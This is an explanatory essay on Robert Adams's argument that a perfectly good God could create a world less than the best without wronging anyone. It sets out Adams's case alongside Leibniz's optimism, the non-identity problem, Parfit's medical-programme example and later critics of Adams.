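# Robert Adams's argument that creating less than the best wrongs no one

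## What was Adams arguing against?

In *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams argued against the view that an all-powerful, morally perfect creator would have to make the best possible world. Many philosophers and theologians have held this view, and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) famously concluded that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Adams argued that a perfectly good God could create a less good world without wronging anyone or showing any fault of character.

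Adams (1937–2024) was a philosopher and an ordained minister. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robert M. Adams ’59*, he earned a divinity degree in 1962 and a doctorate in philosophy at Cornell in 1969. He was teaching at the University of Michigan when the paper came out and later held posts at UCLA, Yale and Oxford.

### Proposition (P)

Adams argues against a principle he labels (P): if a perfectly good moral agent created any world, that world would have to be the best the agent could create. (P) restricts what such an agent could create but does not require it to create anything. The best world an agent with little power could create might be modest. An omnipotent God can create any world that involves no contradiction, so the best world God could create is the best of all logically possible worlds.

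In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way that everything could have been, at every time and place. The actual world is one possible world. A history exactly like ours, except that one person had one fewer headache, is a different one. Worlds can also differ in everything, including who lives in them. A creator who chooses a world therefore chooses the whole of history at once, with all its inhabitants, and can make only one such choice.

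The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* sets out the usual account, on which a perfectly good being's desires, character and actions could not be morally better. Philosophers call such a being morally unsurpassable. They mean goodness in a familiar sense, which includes caring how the lives of sentient creatures go. John Stuart Mill asked in 1865 what anyone could mean by calling God good if divine goodness were quite unlike human goodness. Adams appeals to a moral ideal that Jews and Christians hold up for human beings too, and he does not try to escape (P) by claiming that God's goodness is of a different kind.

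(P) is a problem for religious believers because, together with the belief that an omnipotent and perfectly good God made this world, it implies that this world is the best possible. Someone who finds that incredible can use (P) to conclude that no such God made it. Lougheed (2022), in *God's Choice of a World*, notes that many people, perhaps most, share the intuition that things could go much better than they do.

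The view that God must create the best world also makes it hard to explain how God created freely. If God is perfectly good by nature, and perfect goodness leaves only one world open, it is hard to see how God could have chosen otherwise. Leibniz replied that the choice was morally necessary but not absolutely necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* objects that this reply conflicts with his own premises. He held that God exists and is perfect by absolute necessity, and that it would be a contradiction for a perfect God to do less than the best. Since whatever follows necessarily from a necessary truth is itself necessary, God's choice of the best would be absolutely necessary too.

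### Why Leibniz held it

Leibniz accepted these drawbacks because he thought the alternative was worse. In the extracts from his *Theodicy* (1710) that make up *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, he starts from the premise that a lesser good "is a kind of evil" when it stands in the way of a greater one. If God could have done better, there would be something to correct in what God did. God could fall short of the best only by lacking the good will to aim at it, the knowledge to find it, or the strength to carry it out. A being with perfect goodness, wisdom and power lacks none of these, so God does the best.

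That argument assumes that there is a best world to choose, and Leibniz argued for this separately. He held that God never acts without a reason. If for every possible world there were a better one, God would have no sufficient reason to choose any particular world, and so would have made none. Similarly, someone who decided to make a sphere of matter, but had no reason to prefer any size, would have no reason to make a sphere of one size rather than another. But a world does exist, so Leibniz concluded that one of the possible worlds must be the best.

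Leibniz said that we must infer that our world is the best from the fact that God chose it, not from comparing it with other possible worlds. He admitted that he could not show in detail why a world without sin or suffering would be worse. He also did not mean that the best world is the happiest for each creature in it. In his view, the happiness of rational creatures is only one of God's aims, and a part of the best whole need not be as good as God could have made it.

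Adams traces Leibniz's acceptance of (P) to act utilitarianism, the view that one must always bring about the best state of affairs one can. (P) follows from this view almost immediately. A possible world is a complete state of affairs, so a creator who makes a lesser world brings about less than the best it can. According to act utilitarianism, that breaches a moral obligation, which a perfectly good agent never does. Adams concedes this reasoning and agrees that anyone who judges God by act-utilitarian standards has to accept (P).

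Adams's evidence that Leibniz judged God in this way is a passage in the *Theodicy* (Part I, section 25). Leibniz considers a queen who commits or permits a crime on the pretext of saving the state. He says she ought not to, because the crime is certain and the danger to the state is doubtful. But for God nothing is doubtful, and nothing can override what Leibniz calls the rule of the best. Adams takes him to mean that human beings should keep to rules that serve the general good because they cannot foresee most of the results of their actions, while God foresees everything and so must weigh each act directly by its results.

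Whether Leibniz should be called a "utilitarian" is disputed. Hao Dong, in *Leibniz as a Virtue Ethicist*, reports that most scholars who take an explicit position read him as some kind of consequentialist, someone who holds that an act's results determine whether it is right. Adams's reading is in line with theirs. Dong thinks the majority is mistaken, and that Leibniz put the agent's virtues first and the results second. Leibniz clearly cared about more than happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Ethics*, he recognised three kinds of good: the perfection or harmony of things, virtue, and pleasure. He defined justice as the charity of the wise, by which he meant love guided by wisdom.

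If Dong is right, Leibniz's God picks the best world because that is what a wise and loving being would do, and rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to answer Leibniz. Leibniz's remark that to do less good than one could is to lack wisdom or goodness seems, on its face, to be a claim about character. Adams would then have to answer him on character as well, as he attempts to do in the second half of his case.

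### Doing wrong and wronging someone

Almost everything that follows depends on the distinction between doing wrong and wronging someone, which ordinary speech tends to blur. Brendan de Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, illustrates it with someone who stamps on your sand castle out of destructive glee. That person has done wrong and has also wronged you. A bystander may be indignant, but you are the one who can fittingly resent it and who has to decide whether to forgive.

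An act can be wrong without wronging anyone. Suppose a traveller blows up a magnificent rock arch on an island that nobody owns and nobody will ever visit again. Many people would call this wrong, though it is hard to name anyone it wrongs. Similarly, if there is an act-utilitarian duty to bring about the best, a creator who makes a lesser world violates it even if every creature in that world is delighted to be there. Someone who rejects this duty but still thinks the creator has done wrong needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that the creator has wronged someone.

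De Kenessey argues that talk of wronging someone conflates two things. I may wrong you by infringing a right, such as a right over your body or property, or one I gave you by making a promise. I may also wrong you in the sense that you can fittingly hold me to account for what I did, and de Kenessey thinks your welfare can sometimes make this fitting even where you had no such right. Adams, writing half a century earlier, does not draw this distinction, but he addresses much of the same issue by asking about kindness as well as rights. A creature with no right to a better life might still resent a maker who cared too little about it. So Adams has to show that the maker of a lesser world need not violate anyone's rights or be less kind to anyone than a perfectly good agent must be.

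### What Adams assumes and what he leaves alone

Adams sees no good reason to believe that there is a best possible world, since for every world there might be a better one. But he cannot prove that there is none, so he assumes for the sake of argument that there is, which makes his task harder than it had to be.

In another respect Adams makes his task much easier, by assuming that the right standards of moral goodness are not utilitarian. He argues neither against utilitarianism nor for the standards he puts in its place, because either task would have made the paper unmanageably large. Nothing in the paper therefore requires a convinced act utilitarian to give up (P). This limit seems fair for a sixteen-page paper, and many people with no religious belief also deny that one must always produce the best outcome. Still, the assumption is a large one, given that Adams himself ties the best-known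 defence of (P) to utilitarian ethics.

Adams claims only that rejecting (P) is consistent with the ethics of the Judeo-Christian tradition. Believers have to hold that the actual world is good, and he argues that they can do so consistently without claiming that it is the best possible. He grants that Plato accepted something like (P) and that some Christians have been utilitarians, but neither fact refutes him. A critic would have to show that some moral commitment typical of the tradition leads to (P).

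Adams also does not offer a complete theodicy, an account of why a good and all-powerful God would permit evil. In his first footnote, he claims only that the paper is relevant to the problem of evil. Even if God may make *some* world that falls short of the best, it does not follow that God may make this one, with its wars and diseases. Adams says his points would need fuller discussion if the question were whether a perfectly good God could have created the actual world.

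### The plan of the paper

Adams sets utilitarianism aside and sees only two types of possible reason for accepting (P). One is that a creator who knowingly made a lesser world would necessarily wrong someone, or treat someone less kindly than a perfectly good agent must. The other is that choosing a lesser world would reveal a defect of character, even if the creator neither wronged nor was unkind to anyone.

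In Section II of the paper, Adams addresses the charge of wronging and unkindness by asking who the injured party could be. In Section III, on character, he appeals to grace, a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the one loved. Sections IV and V cover a counterexample in which parents deliberately conceive a child with a severe intellectual disability. People had raised it more than once when Adams defended these views, and he thought it was the basis of the most persuasive objections he had met. He agrees that the parents do something wrong, but denies that they wrong the child.

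Adams does not prove that his two types of reason are the only ones, and his verdict on the parents suggests a third. If they do wrong without wronging their child, perhaps they break a general rule against knowingly bringing into existence a lesser being than one could have. A creator could break such a rule without injuring anyone or showing any obvious vice. In Section V, Adams states a rule of this kind, accepts that it would imply (P), and offers counterexamples to it, beginning with a man who breeds goldfish when he could have bred dogs.

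## Why would no creature be wronged by a world that is less than the best?

Adams answers the charge of wronging in Section II of his paper. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from God, nothing exists that God has not created. So if God wrongs anyone by making a lesser world, or treats anyone unkindly, the victim must be one of God's creatures.
2. No one can wrong a merely possible being (someone who could have existed but never does) or treat one unkindly. So the creatures whom God chose not to make are not victims.
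3. God could make a lesser world whose creatures would not exist in the best world, have lives worth having, and would not have been happier in any other world.
4. No creature in such a world would have been better off if God had made a different one.
5. If no other choice would have been better for a creature, God's choice neither wrongs that creature nor treats it unkindly.
6. Therefore God could make a lesser world without wronging anyone or treating anyone unkindly.

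Step 4 follows from step 3. Steps 2 and 5 are moral claims, and a critic could attack either. Step 3 concerns which worlds are possible. Adams calls it only "fairly plausible" and has a fallback argument in case it is false.

Suppose the best possible world, B, contains just two creatures, *c* and *d*, whose lifetime happiness is 100 and 90. A lesser world, L, contains just *a* and *b*, at 60 and 50. Each of the four exists in only one possible world. A life at zero is neither better nor worse for the one who lives it than never existing. B is the best world by assumption, so the example does not assume that total happiness is the right way to rank worlds.

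### Beings who never exist

Adams argues that if God makes L, God does not wrong *c* and *d* by leaving them out, even though they would have had splendid lives. He holds that the moral community consists of actual beings. Only they have rights, and we have obligations only to them. Since *c* and *d* never exist, there is no one for God to have wronged.

Adams considers the objection that we seem to have duties to future generations, who do not exist yet and may never exist. He thinks that such talk is conditional, meaning that if future people do exist, we will have wronged them by acting in certain ways. Suppose a company buries toxic waste that will leak in 300 years. It will have wronged anyone who then lives nearby and falls ill, but if the area is empty, it will have wronged nobody, though it may still have been reckless. Such duties cannot require us to bring future people into existence,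 because if we don't, there is nobody we have wronged.

This explains how the claim fits with our other beliefs more than it argues for the claim, but some people who otherwise disagree with Adams support it. In *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*, Grover (2003) criticises much of Adams's paper but accepts that merely possible creatures have no rights and no complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a similar view held by Finneron-Burns. She works within contractualism, which tests conduct by principles that no one could reasonably reject. She thinks we owe justification to people who will one day exist, but not to people who are merely possible.

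The main difficulty for such views comes from miserable lives. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, imagines that we can either create Misery, whose life would be wretched, or create no one. Clearly we must not create her. But strong actualism judges every option only by the interests of people who actually exist. If we do not create Misery, she does not exist and her interests do not count, so the view implies that creating her would have been permissible too. The view does even worse when we have to create either Misery or someone equally wretched, because it implies that whichever of them we create, we ought to have created the other.

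Adams does not need strong actualism. On his account of future generations, we ask whom we will have wronged if we act and they come to exist. If we created Misery, she would have a serious complaint, which is reason enough not to create her. If we decline to create Joy, who would have been happy, nobody exists to complain. This is close to weak actualism, which judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose it. So Adams can accept that a possible being's suffering bears on what we should do. He only has to deny that a being who never exists has a complaint about not existing.

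Spencer also rejects weak actualism, but his view still gives Adams the result he needs. He thinks that if we create Joy, then creating her was obligatory, because it was better for her and worse for nobody. If we do not create her, either choice was permissible. The obligation to create Joy therefore exists only if we fulfill it, so nobody ever violates it.

Adams denies only that God owes it to *c* to create *c*, so he can also accept that the happiness *c* would have enjoyed is some reason to create *c*. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* distinguishes requiring reasons, which can ground an obligation, from commendatory reasons, which can make an act good without making it obligatory.

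Some philosophers would give merely possible people more weight than this. Caspar Hare, summarising his 2007 paper *Voices From Another World*, writes that we should sometimes ask how someone else, who may never exist, would have fared in your place, rather than how you would otherwise have fared. If he is right, the happiness that *c* and *d* would have had might count against making L. That alone would not show that God had wronged *c* and *d*. But if being passed over were a wrong, God would also wrong *a* and *b* by making B, since every world leaves out some possible creatures.

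A critic could reply that God should at least keep the complaints as small as possible, but this would bring back the utilitarian standard that Adams set aside at the start. If God makes L, *c* and *d* miss out on 190 units of happiness between them. If God makes B, *a* and *b* miss out on 110, so on the critic's view God should make B. When we count complaints this way, the world with the smallest total complaint is always the world with the greatest total happiness.

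### The three characteristics

That leaves the creatures God does make. Adams thinks God could create a lesser world with these characteristics:

- None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world (the absence condition).
- None of its creatures has a life so miserable on the whole that never existing would have been better for it (the worthwhile-life condition).
- No creature in it would have been happier, on the whole, in another possible world where it could have existed (the happiness condition).

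L has all three characteristics. Neither *a* nor *b* exists in B. Their lives, at 60 and 50, are well above zero. Neither could have been happier in another world, because neither exists in any other world.

If God had made some other world instead of L, some creatures in L might not have existed. The worthwhile-life condition guarantees that they would have gained nothing from that choice. Any creature in L that would still have existed would have been no happier, by the happiness condition. So no alternative would have benefited anyone in L. Adams thinks it obvious that God has then wronged no creature in L and has treated each of them with perfect kindness.

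I might still wrong you without making you worse off. If I promise to return your broken umbrella and then throw it away, you may have lost nothing of value, but I have broken my word. Adams grants in a footnote that people may have rights to things that would not benefit them, but he sees no plausible reason to think that a right not to be created is one of them. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, reports that David Basinger accepts Adams's view of personal identity but insists that God might still wrong individuals in a world with all three characteristics. The dispute is part of the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can be bad for people who owe their worthwhile lives to it. In the case of L, Basinger's side would have to name a right that God violates by giving *a* the happiest life *a* could have had.

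The worthwhile-life condition also assumes that we can compare a life with never existing, and there is a well-known argument that we cannot. Suppose a world without Misery is better for her than the world in which she suffers. Then it seems that world would still have been better for her if it had been actual. But she would not have existed then, and nothing can be better or worse for someone who does not exist. So the world without her cannot be better for her. Spencer rejects the second step. A living person can prefer a world in which she never exists, although she has no preferences in that world, and he thinks the same holds for what is in her interests.

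Adams needs some answer of this kind. If never existing could not be better for anyone, every life, however dreadful, would satisfy the worthwhile-life condition. The argument would then imply that a creator wrongs no one by making creatures that could exist only in torment. Adams could also avoid comparing existence with never existing by requiring only that each life be good for the creature that lives it.

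Adams expects most doubts to be about the happiness condition, which depends on whether the same creature could exist in more than one world. Grover points out that if no creature could, every world satisfies the condition automatically. Leibniz held that each created substance belongs to a single possible world. On his own metaphysics, then, every lesser world satisfies both the absence condition and the happiness condition, and it remains only to show that its creatures have worthwhile lives. That is an embarrassment for Leibniz, but few philosophers today share his view of identity. Most would say that I could have had a somewhat happier life and still been me.

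The argument depends a good deal on how we settle such questions. In a 1996 criticism that Kraay also reports, Michael Levine objected that Adams's criterion of personal identity is counterintuitive and that Adams merely stipulates it. The example of B and L is open to the same objection, because the claim that *a* exists only in L is simply a stipulation.

### Two complaints

Suppose that *a* and *b* could also have existed in a third world, N, where *a* is happier and *b* is much less happy.

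| World | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (the best) | – | – | 100 | 90 |
| L | 60 | 50 | – | – |
| N | 70 | 20 | – | – |

L no longer satisfies the happiness condition, because *a* would have been happier in N. N does not satisfy it either, because *b* would have been happier in L. Both worlds still satisfy the other two conditions. Adams supposes, for the sake of argument, that no world except the best satisfies the happiness condition, and that God makes a lesser world anyway. If God makes L, has God wronged *a*, whose happiness is 60 but could have been 70?

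Adams considers two complaints that *a* might make. One is a claim to special treatment, that God should have put *a* in better circumstances even if this put some other creature in worse ones. In the example, *a* is asking for N, which would give *a* 10 more and *b* 30 less. Adams calls this complaint unreasonable and says it would not show that *a*'s rights were violated. If God had made N, *b* could have asked for L in the same way, and God could not have satisfied them both.

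He says very little about why the complaint is unreasonable, and the numbers in this example favor his view. If *a* had 100 in N and *b* had 49, God would have withheld a large benefit from *a* to spare *b* a trivial loss. Many people would think *a* had something to complain about, though it would still be hard to say which of *a*'s rights God had violated.

The other complaint is more principled, since *a* asks for no favour. According to *a*, God should have followed a rule that protects everyone: never create a world in which some creature would have been happier in another world you could have made. Adams shows that this complaint defeats itself:

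1. L breaks the rule, because *a* would have been happier in N.
2. N breaks the rule, because *b* would have been happier in L.
3. L and N are the only worlds in which *a* exists.
4. So a creator who followed the rule would not have made any world containing *a*. Such a creator would have made B.
5. Never existing would not have been better for *a* than a life at 60.

So *a* could not have gained anything from God's following the rule, and Adams concludes that God did not wrong *a* by ignoring it. The reasoning does not depend on the numbers. *a* exists only in lesser worlds, by the absence condition, and Adams supposes that every lesser world contains someone who would have been happier in another world. The rule therefore excludes every world that contains *a*.

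This does not show that the rule is bad. An impartial observer could still endorse it and might think that God did wrong by breaking it. But *a* cannot treat God's breaking it as an injury to *a*.

Neither reply covers a case in which God could have made a further world, still worse than B, with *a* at 70 and *b* at 50. If God makes L instead, *a* can complain that God could have made *a* happier without making anyone less happy. In saying this, *a* is not demanding special treatment. The complaint is not self-defeating either, because nobody in the further world would have been happier in any other world, so a creator who followed *a*'s rule could have made it. Section II contains no answer to this complaint.

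Adams does not need one to refute proposition (P), though. If some lesser world satisfies all three conditions, God can make that world. If none satisfies the happiness condition, Adams can rely on his replies to the two complaints. Either way, God could make some lesser world without wronging anyone. It does not follow that God could make *any* lesser world in which the lives are worth having without wronging anyone.

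### Which conclusion needs which condition

The claim that God does not wrong *c* and *d* by not creating them rests entirely on the view that merely possible beings have no grounds for complaint, so it needs none of the three conditions.

How to answer the creatures God does make depends on their complaint. If *a* complains that God should have made the best world, B, the absence condition and the worthwhile-life condition are enough to answer it, because *a* would not have existed in B and is no worse off for existing. This answer works even when N is possible and *a* could have been happier there. Since (P) is a claim about the best world, this answer is arguably the most important. The happiness condition answers the remaining complaints, that God should have made a different lesser world.

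If the worthwhile-life condition and the happiness condition both hold, the absence condition is unnecessary. If *a* existed in B, but only at 40, *a* would still have no reason to wish that God had made B. Grover therefore omits the absence condition when he defines an "Adams world" as a world in which every creature's life is worth having and no creature would have been happier in another world. By this definition, the best world can be an Adams world, as B is in the example.

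Grover notes that a world without any living things is also an Adams world, because it contains no creature that could fail either condition. This gives a simple argument for Adams's conclusion, since God could make a lifeless world, which would be worse than B and would wrong nobody. Adams does not argue this way, and the argument would be of little use to believers, who want to know whether God could have made a lesser world with people in it.

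Without the happiness condition, the reply depends on the absence condition. The principled complaint is self-defeating only because *a* does not exist in B. If *a* had existed there at 80, a creator who followed the rule could have made B, and *a* would have been 20 better off, so the reply would fail.

The argument depends on the worthwhile-life condition throughout. If *a*'s life were at minus 10, any choice that kept *a* from existing would have been better for *a*, and *a* could complain about having been created at all. Grover thinks this holds even if the creature could not have had a better life in any world, and even if sparing it would have meant greater harm to others. He says that a harm the creator could avoid only by doing more harm is still a harm. Whether every life in our own world meets the condition is a separate question.

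### Kindness

Adams finds it harder to show that God is never unkind than to show that God never wrongs anyone. If a world satisfies the happiness condition, there is no difficulty, because God could not have made any of its creatures happier. But suppose God makes L when N was possible. The reply to the principled complaint shows that *a* has no grievance, but God still could have made *a* happier and chose not to. One can be less than kind to people without violating their rights. Adams says the matter is too complicated to discuss adequately in his paper, and he makes only three observations.

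He first points out that those who think God made the best world have the same problem, because nothing guarantees that the best world satisfies the happiness condition. Suppose that *c*, who has 100 in B, would have had 110 in some lesser world. Then by making B, God passed up a chance to make *c* happier. Grover also accepts that the best world might contain creatures like this. He thinks they have no reasonable objection as long as their lives are good overall, since they would be asking for a worse world so that their own lives could go better.

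Adams then concedes that if kindness to a person is the same thing as a tendency to promote that person's happiness, God is less than perfectly kind to anyone whom God could have made even slightly happier. He does not decide whether they are the same, but he thinks they are at least closely related.

Finally, Adams argues that a perfectly good God could be less than perfectly kind to some creatures in this sense. God could still be very kind to all of them by giving each a very satisfying life, even if some would have been slightly happier in another world. And even a perfectly good agent may have weighty reasons for giving someone less happiness than they could have had. Others have suggested that God might do so to punish someone, to avoid interfering with another person's freedom, or to create the best possible world. Adams adds that God might want to create and love all of a certain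 group of creatures, even though some of them would have been happier without the others. Parents do something similar when they have a third child, knowing that the older two will get less of their time. Adams considers God's desire to create and love the whole group as legitimate a reason as the desire to create the best possible world.

This reply requires more than the worthwhile-life condition. A life at 1 is worth having, but a creator who gave *a* such a life when 70 was possible would not be "very kind" to *a* in any ordinary sense. Adams speaks of very satisfying lives that might have been slightly happier. L fits that description reasonably well, since *a* misses out on 10, but N fits it badly, since *b* has 20 and could have had 50.

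Kraay's objection to Chris Tucker bears on the appeal to a favoured group of creatures. Tucker reads Adams as saying that God's special connections with certain people can justify choosing less than the best. Kraay replies that when God is deciding what to create, no people exist yet for God to be connected with. He cites Adams's own claim that God cannot have obligations to merely possible beings, and sees no reason why special relationships should be different.

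The objection seems stronger against Tucker's version than against what Adams wrote in Section II. Adams writes there of a desire to create and love certain creatures, not of a relationship with them, and a couple can want a child before there is one to have a relationship with. The comparison is imperfect because a couple usually wants a child but no particular one, whereas Adams's God wants *a* and *b*. But an omniscient creator would know exactly who *a* and *b* would be, and could want them to exist before they did.

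## Can people be wronged by the very act that gave them good lives?

Adams tests his reasoning on human parents, who also decide who will exist. In his Case (A), a couple become so interested in children with severe intellectual disabilities that they want one of their own. (Adams wrote "retarded", the usual term in 1972.) They want to love the child, help it develop its abilities as far as possible and make it as happy as it can be. They cannot adopt, so they take a drug that damages the genes and chromosomes in reproductive cells, knowing that any child they then conceive will have a severe intellectual disability.

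Everything goes as they hoped. They have plenty of money, so nobody else will ever have to pay for the child's care, and they devote themselves to the child. The child has some pains and frustrations and will never experience many of the higher intellectual, aesthetic and social joys, but is happy on the whole.

Adams agrees with his critics that the parents do something wrong, though for reasons that do not depend on any injury to the child. The objection he has to meet here is that they wrong *the child*. If they do, the principle behind Section II of his paper is false. He restates that principle as two conditions. When a creature meets both, its maker has not wronged it by creating it:

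- Never existing would not have been better for the creature (the worthwhile-life condition, applied to a single creature).
- Anyone whose existence began in better or happier circumstances would have been someone else (the identity condition).

Adams adds in a footnote that the conditions are jointly sufficient but not necessary, so a creature that fails one of them may still have no complaint. To refute him, a critic needs a case in which a maker wrongs a creature that meets both conditions.

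The child in Case (A) seems to meet both. Suppose its lifetime happiness is 40, and a child conceived without the drug would have had 80. The child with 80 would have been a different person, as a sibling would be, and the child with 40 would never have existed without the drug. So the drug did not reduce that child's happiness by 40.

The identity condition concerns only how a creature comes into existence. The child might have been happier if it had never broken a leg, for example, but the broken leg has nothing to do with the drug. This limit matters more for God, who on the traditional view is responsible for a creature's whole life. Someone who meets both conditions has no complaint about God's decision to create them, but may still have complaints about what happened to them afterwards.

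Adams also explains why many people feel that the parents wronged the child. The parents may come to feel guilty, as they should, and the child is the natural focus for their guilt. We also easily confuse Case (A) with injury in the womb. If a woman takes a harmful drug in the sixth month of pregnancy, the drug makes an existing child worse off, and Adams finds it more reasonable to say that she has wronged that child. Finally, we are careless about identity. People ask what their lives would have been like if they had been born in the Middle Ages, forgetting that a person born then would have been someone else.

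This explains how the feeling could be mistaken but does not show that it is. After sorting out all these confusions, some people will still feel that the parents wronged the child.

### Parfit and the non-identity problem

Case (A) is an early example of the non-identity problem, in which an act seems wrong because of its effects on certain people, but those people owe their worthwhile lives to it.

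In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1979) extended this reasoning from unusual parents to energy policy. Such a policy affects where people live, work and travel, and therefore whom they marry and when they conceive. After a few decades, almost nobody is born who would have been born under a different policy. If we use up all the oil and coal, the people alive in 2140 may think we took more than our share. But if we had conserved fuel, they would not have existed. Adams finds it hard to see how we have injured them if their lives are worth living, though he still thinks we ought to conserve.

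The people whom a long-term decision could leave worse off are mostly alive now, and Adams thinks it would be a mistake always to do what is best for them. In a note to that paper, he credits unpublished ideas of the British philosopher Derek Parfit for much of his understanding of this related point.

Parfit named the non-identity problem and gave it its standard form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Adams's summary (*Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, 1989), Parfit begins by observing that no child my parents conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been me. He suggests that within three centuries at most, a large change of policy would lead to a population made up entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed. Adams guesses it would take much less time.

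The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as a clash between intuitions that cannot all be true. Philosophers most often reject the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. Adams had in effect rejected it in 1972, when he said that the parents do wrong without wronging their child. Parfit went further and argued that it makes no moral difference whether the people affected would otherwise have existed. In *Non-Identity Theodicy* (2020), Vitale calls this position directly opposed to Adams's. If Parfit is right, a creator gains very little by showing that no creature would have been better off under a different choice.

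Parfit's main evidence is a choice between two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. One would test pregnant women for a condition that will give their child a certain disability unless it is treated. The other would test women who are planning to conceive, and would advise those with a different condition, which would cause the same disability, to wait two months until it has passed. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year. Only the pregnancy programme would make particular children better off, because women who wait would have different children. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile.

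Adams is not sure he agrees, and he changes the example. In his version, the treatable condition is a childhood disease that causes the disability after puberty unless doctors treat it by the age of eleven. He thinks most of us would rather test the eleven-year-olds than the women planning to conceive, unless testing the women were much more efficient. This seems right, and it suggests that Parfit's example depends partly on our uncertainty about the moral status of a fetus.

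Vitale, a former student of Adams, notes that Parfit asks us to assume the people born with the disability do not know that the pregnancy programme could have cured them, since knowing this might make the disability harder to bear. Vitale thinks it would, because they would have a complaint that the others lack. That is one explanation, but people also find near misses painful when nobody has wronged them.

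### Could the same person have had a better life?

Adams's reasoning depends most on metaphysics in its identity condition, and Levine criticized the criterion of identity behind that condition as stipulated and counterintuitive. The charge of stipulation has some force against the 1972 paper. Adams says there that a child without the disability would have had a different genetic constitution and "would therefore have been a different person", but he says little to defend that inference.

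Adams adds in 1979 that a person's identity is fixed by their beginning, and he cites Saul Kripke's suggestion that nobody who came from a different egg and sperm could have been the same person. This is fairly intuitive. Leibniz, whom Adams quotes, imagined a man of half-noble birth who is angry with his father for marrying beneath him. The man forgets that if his father had married someone else, the couple would have had a different child.

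But the argument from origins does not quite fit Case (A). Suppose the drug damages an egg the woman already carries, and that without the drug the couple would have conceived with the same egg and sperm. Kripke's suggestion then gives no reason to think that the undamaged child would have been someone else. Adams would have to rely on his weaker claim about genes. Few people would say that altering one gene makes a different person, and identical twins are two people with the same genes.

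Adams can easily repair the case, because he says only that the conditions would hold in Case (A) "or in some very similar case". If the drug takes three months to work, the couple will conceive later than they otherwise would have, from a different egg and sperm. The same is true of Parfit's women who wait two months to conceive.

Levine's objection is more serious when the maker is God. Parents cannot choose which sperm reaches which egg, so Adams needs to show only that a different decision *would* have produced a different child. God can bring about anything possible, so Adams has to show that the same person *could not* have begun in better circumstances. Adams himself calls this question more controversial. In 1979 he answered that the egg and sperm I came from depended on my parents, who depended on theirs, and so on. He found it implausible that all these people could have been the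 same in a radically different history. That may be so, but it leaves open whether I could have begun in slightly better circumstances.

Repetti (2015), in *If God Didn't Satisfice, We Could Still Exist*, argues that Adams's view of identity conflicts with Adams's own religion. According to Repetti, Judeo-Christian theology identifies us with our souls, not our bodies, so God could have given my soul a healthier body in a better world, and that person would have been me. For people who do not believe in souls, he adds that if a fetus is already a subject of experience, it remains the same subject when someone alters its genes.

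The argument about the fetus does not apply to Case (A), because the couple take the drug before they conceive. If they had altered an existing fetus, Adams would probably agree with Repetti, since he is inclined to think that a child injured in the womb is the same person it would have been without the injury.

The argument about souls is harder to answer. A believer might say that God makes each soul for one body. Repetti replies that God was not obliged to do so, and could have made "stem-souls", undifferentiated souls that could have lived as ordinary humans, extraordinary ones or even bats. But Adams needs only one possible lesser world in which God wrongs nobody. If God can make creatures whose souls fit only one body, God can fill a lesser world with them. These creatures could not complain that God should have made stem-souls instead, because those would have been different individuals.

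Adams's case against (P) survives Repetti's objection, but it may not apply to us. If we are stem-souls, God could have given every one of us a better life without leaving anyone out, so the identity condition is false of us. But Christians need not believe that we are stem-souls. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that his soul was not the whole of him. Adams also replies, without relying on metaphysics, that even if a very different life could have been mine, it might contain so little of what I care about that I would have no self-interested reason to prefer it.

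### Wronged but no worse off

Other critics accept what Adams says about identity but deny that it settles the moral question. David Basinger describes a man named Jones whose son would make a happy and fulfilled doctor. Jones wants him in the family business, where the son's life would still be satisfying, but less so, and uses his influence over his son to get his way. Basinger says that Jones wrongs his son, however content the son turns out to be. He proposes that nobody should knowingly lower the quality of life of a person under their control mainly to satisfy their own desires.

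The principle is attractive, but Jones's son does not meet the identity condition, because he already exists and is the same person who could have been a doctor. Basinger's other example, the American author Helen Keller, does not meet it either, since she already existed when she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. The parents in Case (A) also act on a desire of their own, but they do not lessen anyone's quality of life. The case of Jones's son does show that a good life does not by itself excuse whoever controlled it. Adams could accept this, since he never meant the worthwhile-life condition to be enough without the identity condition.

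Basinger needs a case in which someone is wronged although no available alternative would have been better for them. Adams gave something close to one in 1979. Suppose a policy unfairly keeps you off a flight that then crashes. The policy has saved your life, but Adams says this doesn't answer the charge that the policy is unfair to you, because your survival was an accident unrelated to the policy's aim. In Case (A), by contrast, the child's existence is exactly what the parents wanted.

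Another, simpler difference is that the airline could have treated you fairly, and you would have existed to receive that treatment. It is much less clear what the parents in Case (A) could have done for this child that they failed to do. Anyone who thinks they wronged the child has to say which of the child's rights they violated.

In his 1972 footnote on rights that do not benefit their holder, Adams considered only a right not to be created. *Wrongful Life* instead argues for a birthright based on ordinary rights that children have, such as a right to adequate care. Parents violate such a right if they knowingly and avoidably put a child where she cannot enjoy it, and they can do that by bringing her into existence there. So creating a child can violate her rights even if she has no right not to be created.

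This seems to me the best reply to Adams's footnote, and for a child born into certain neglect it is persuasive.

The argument is less persuasive about Case (A), where the parents provide everything the child needs. To show that they violate a right, one would have to assume that the child has a right to normal intelligence, which nobody could ever have satisfied for this child.

Rahul Kumar's view does not need such a right. *Navigating Nonidentity* explains that Kumar develops T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, holding that someone is wronged when others treat her according to a principle that people of her general type could reasonably reject. The relevant type in Case (A) might be "the child this couple will have". Whoever fills that role has reason to reject a principle that lets parents choose a severe disability for their child to satisfy a wish of their own. This particular child fills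 the role, so the parents have wronged it, even though it is no worse off.

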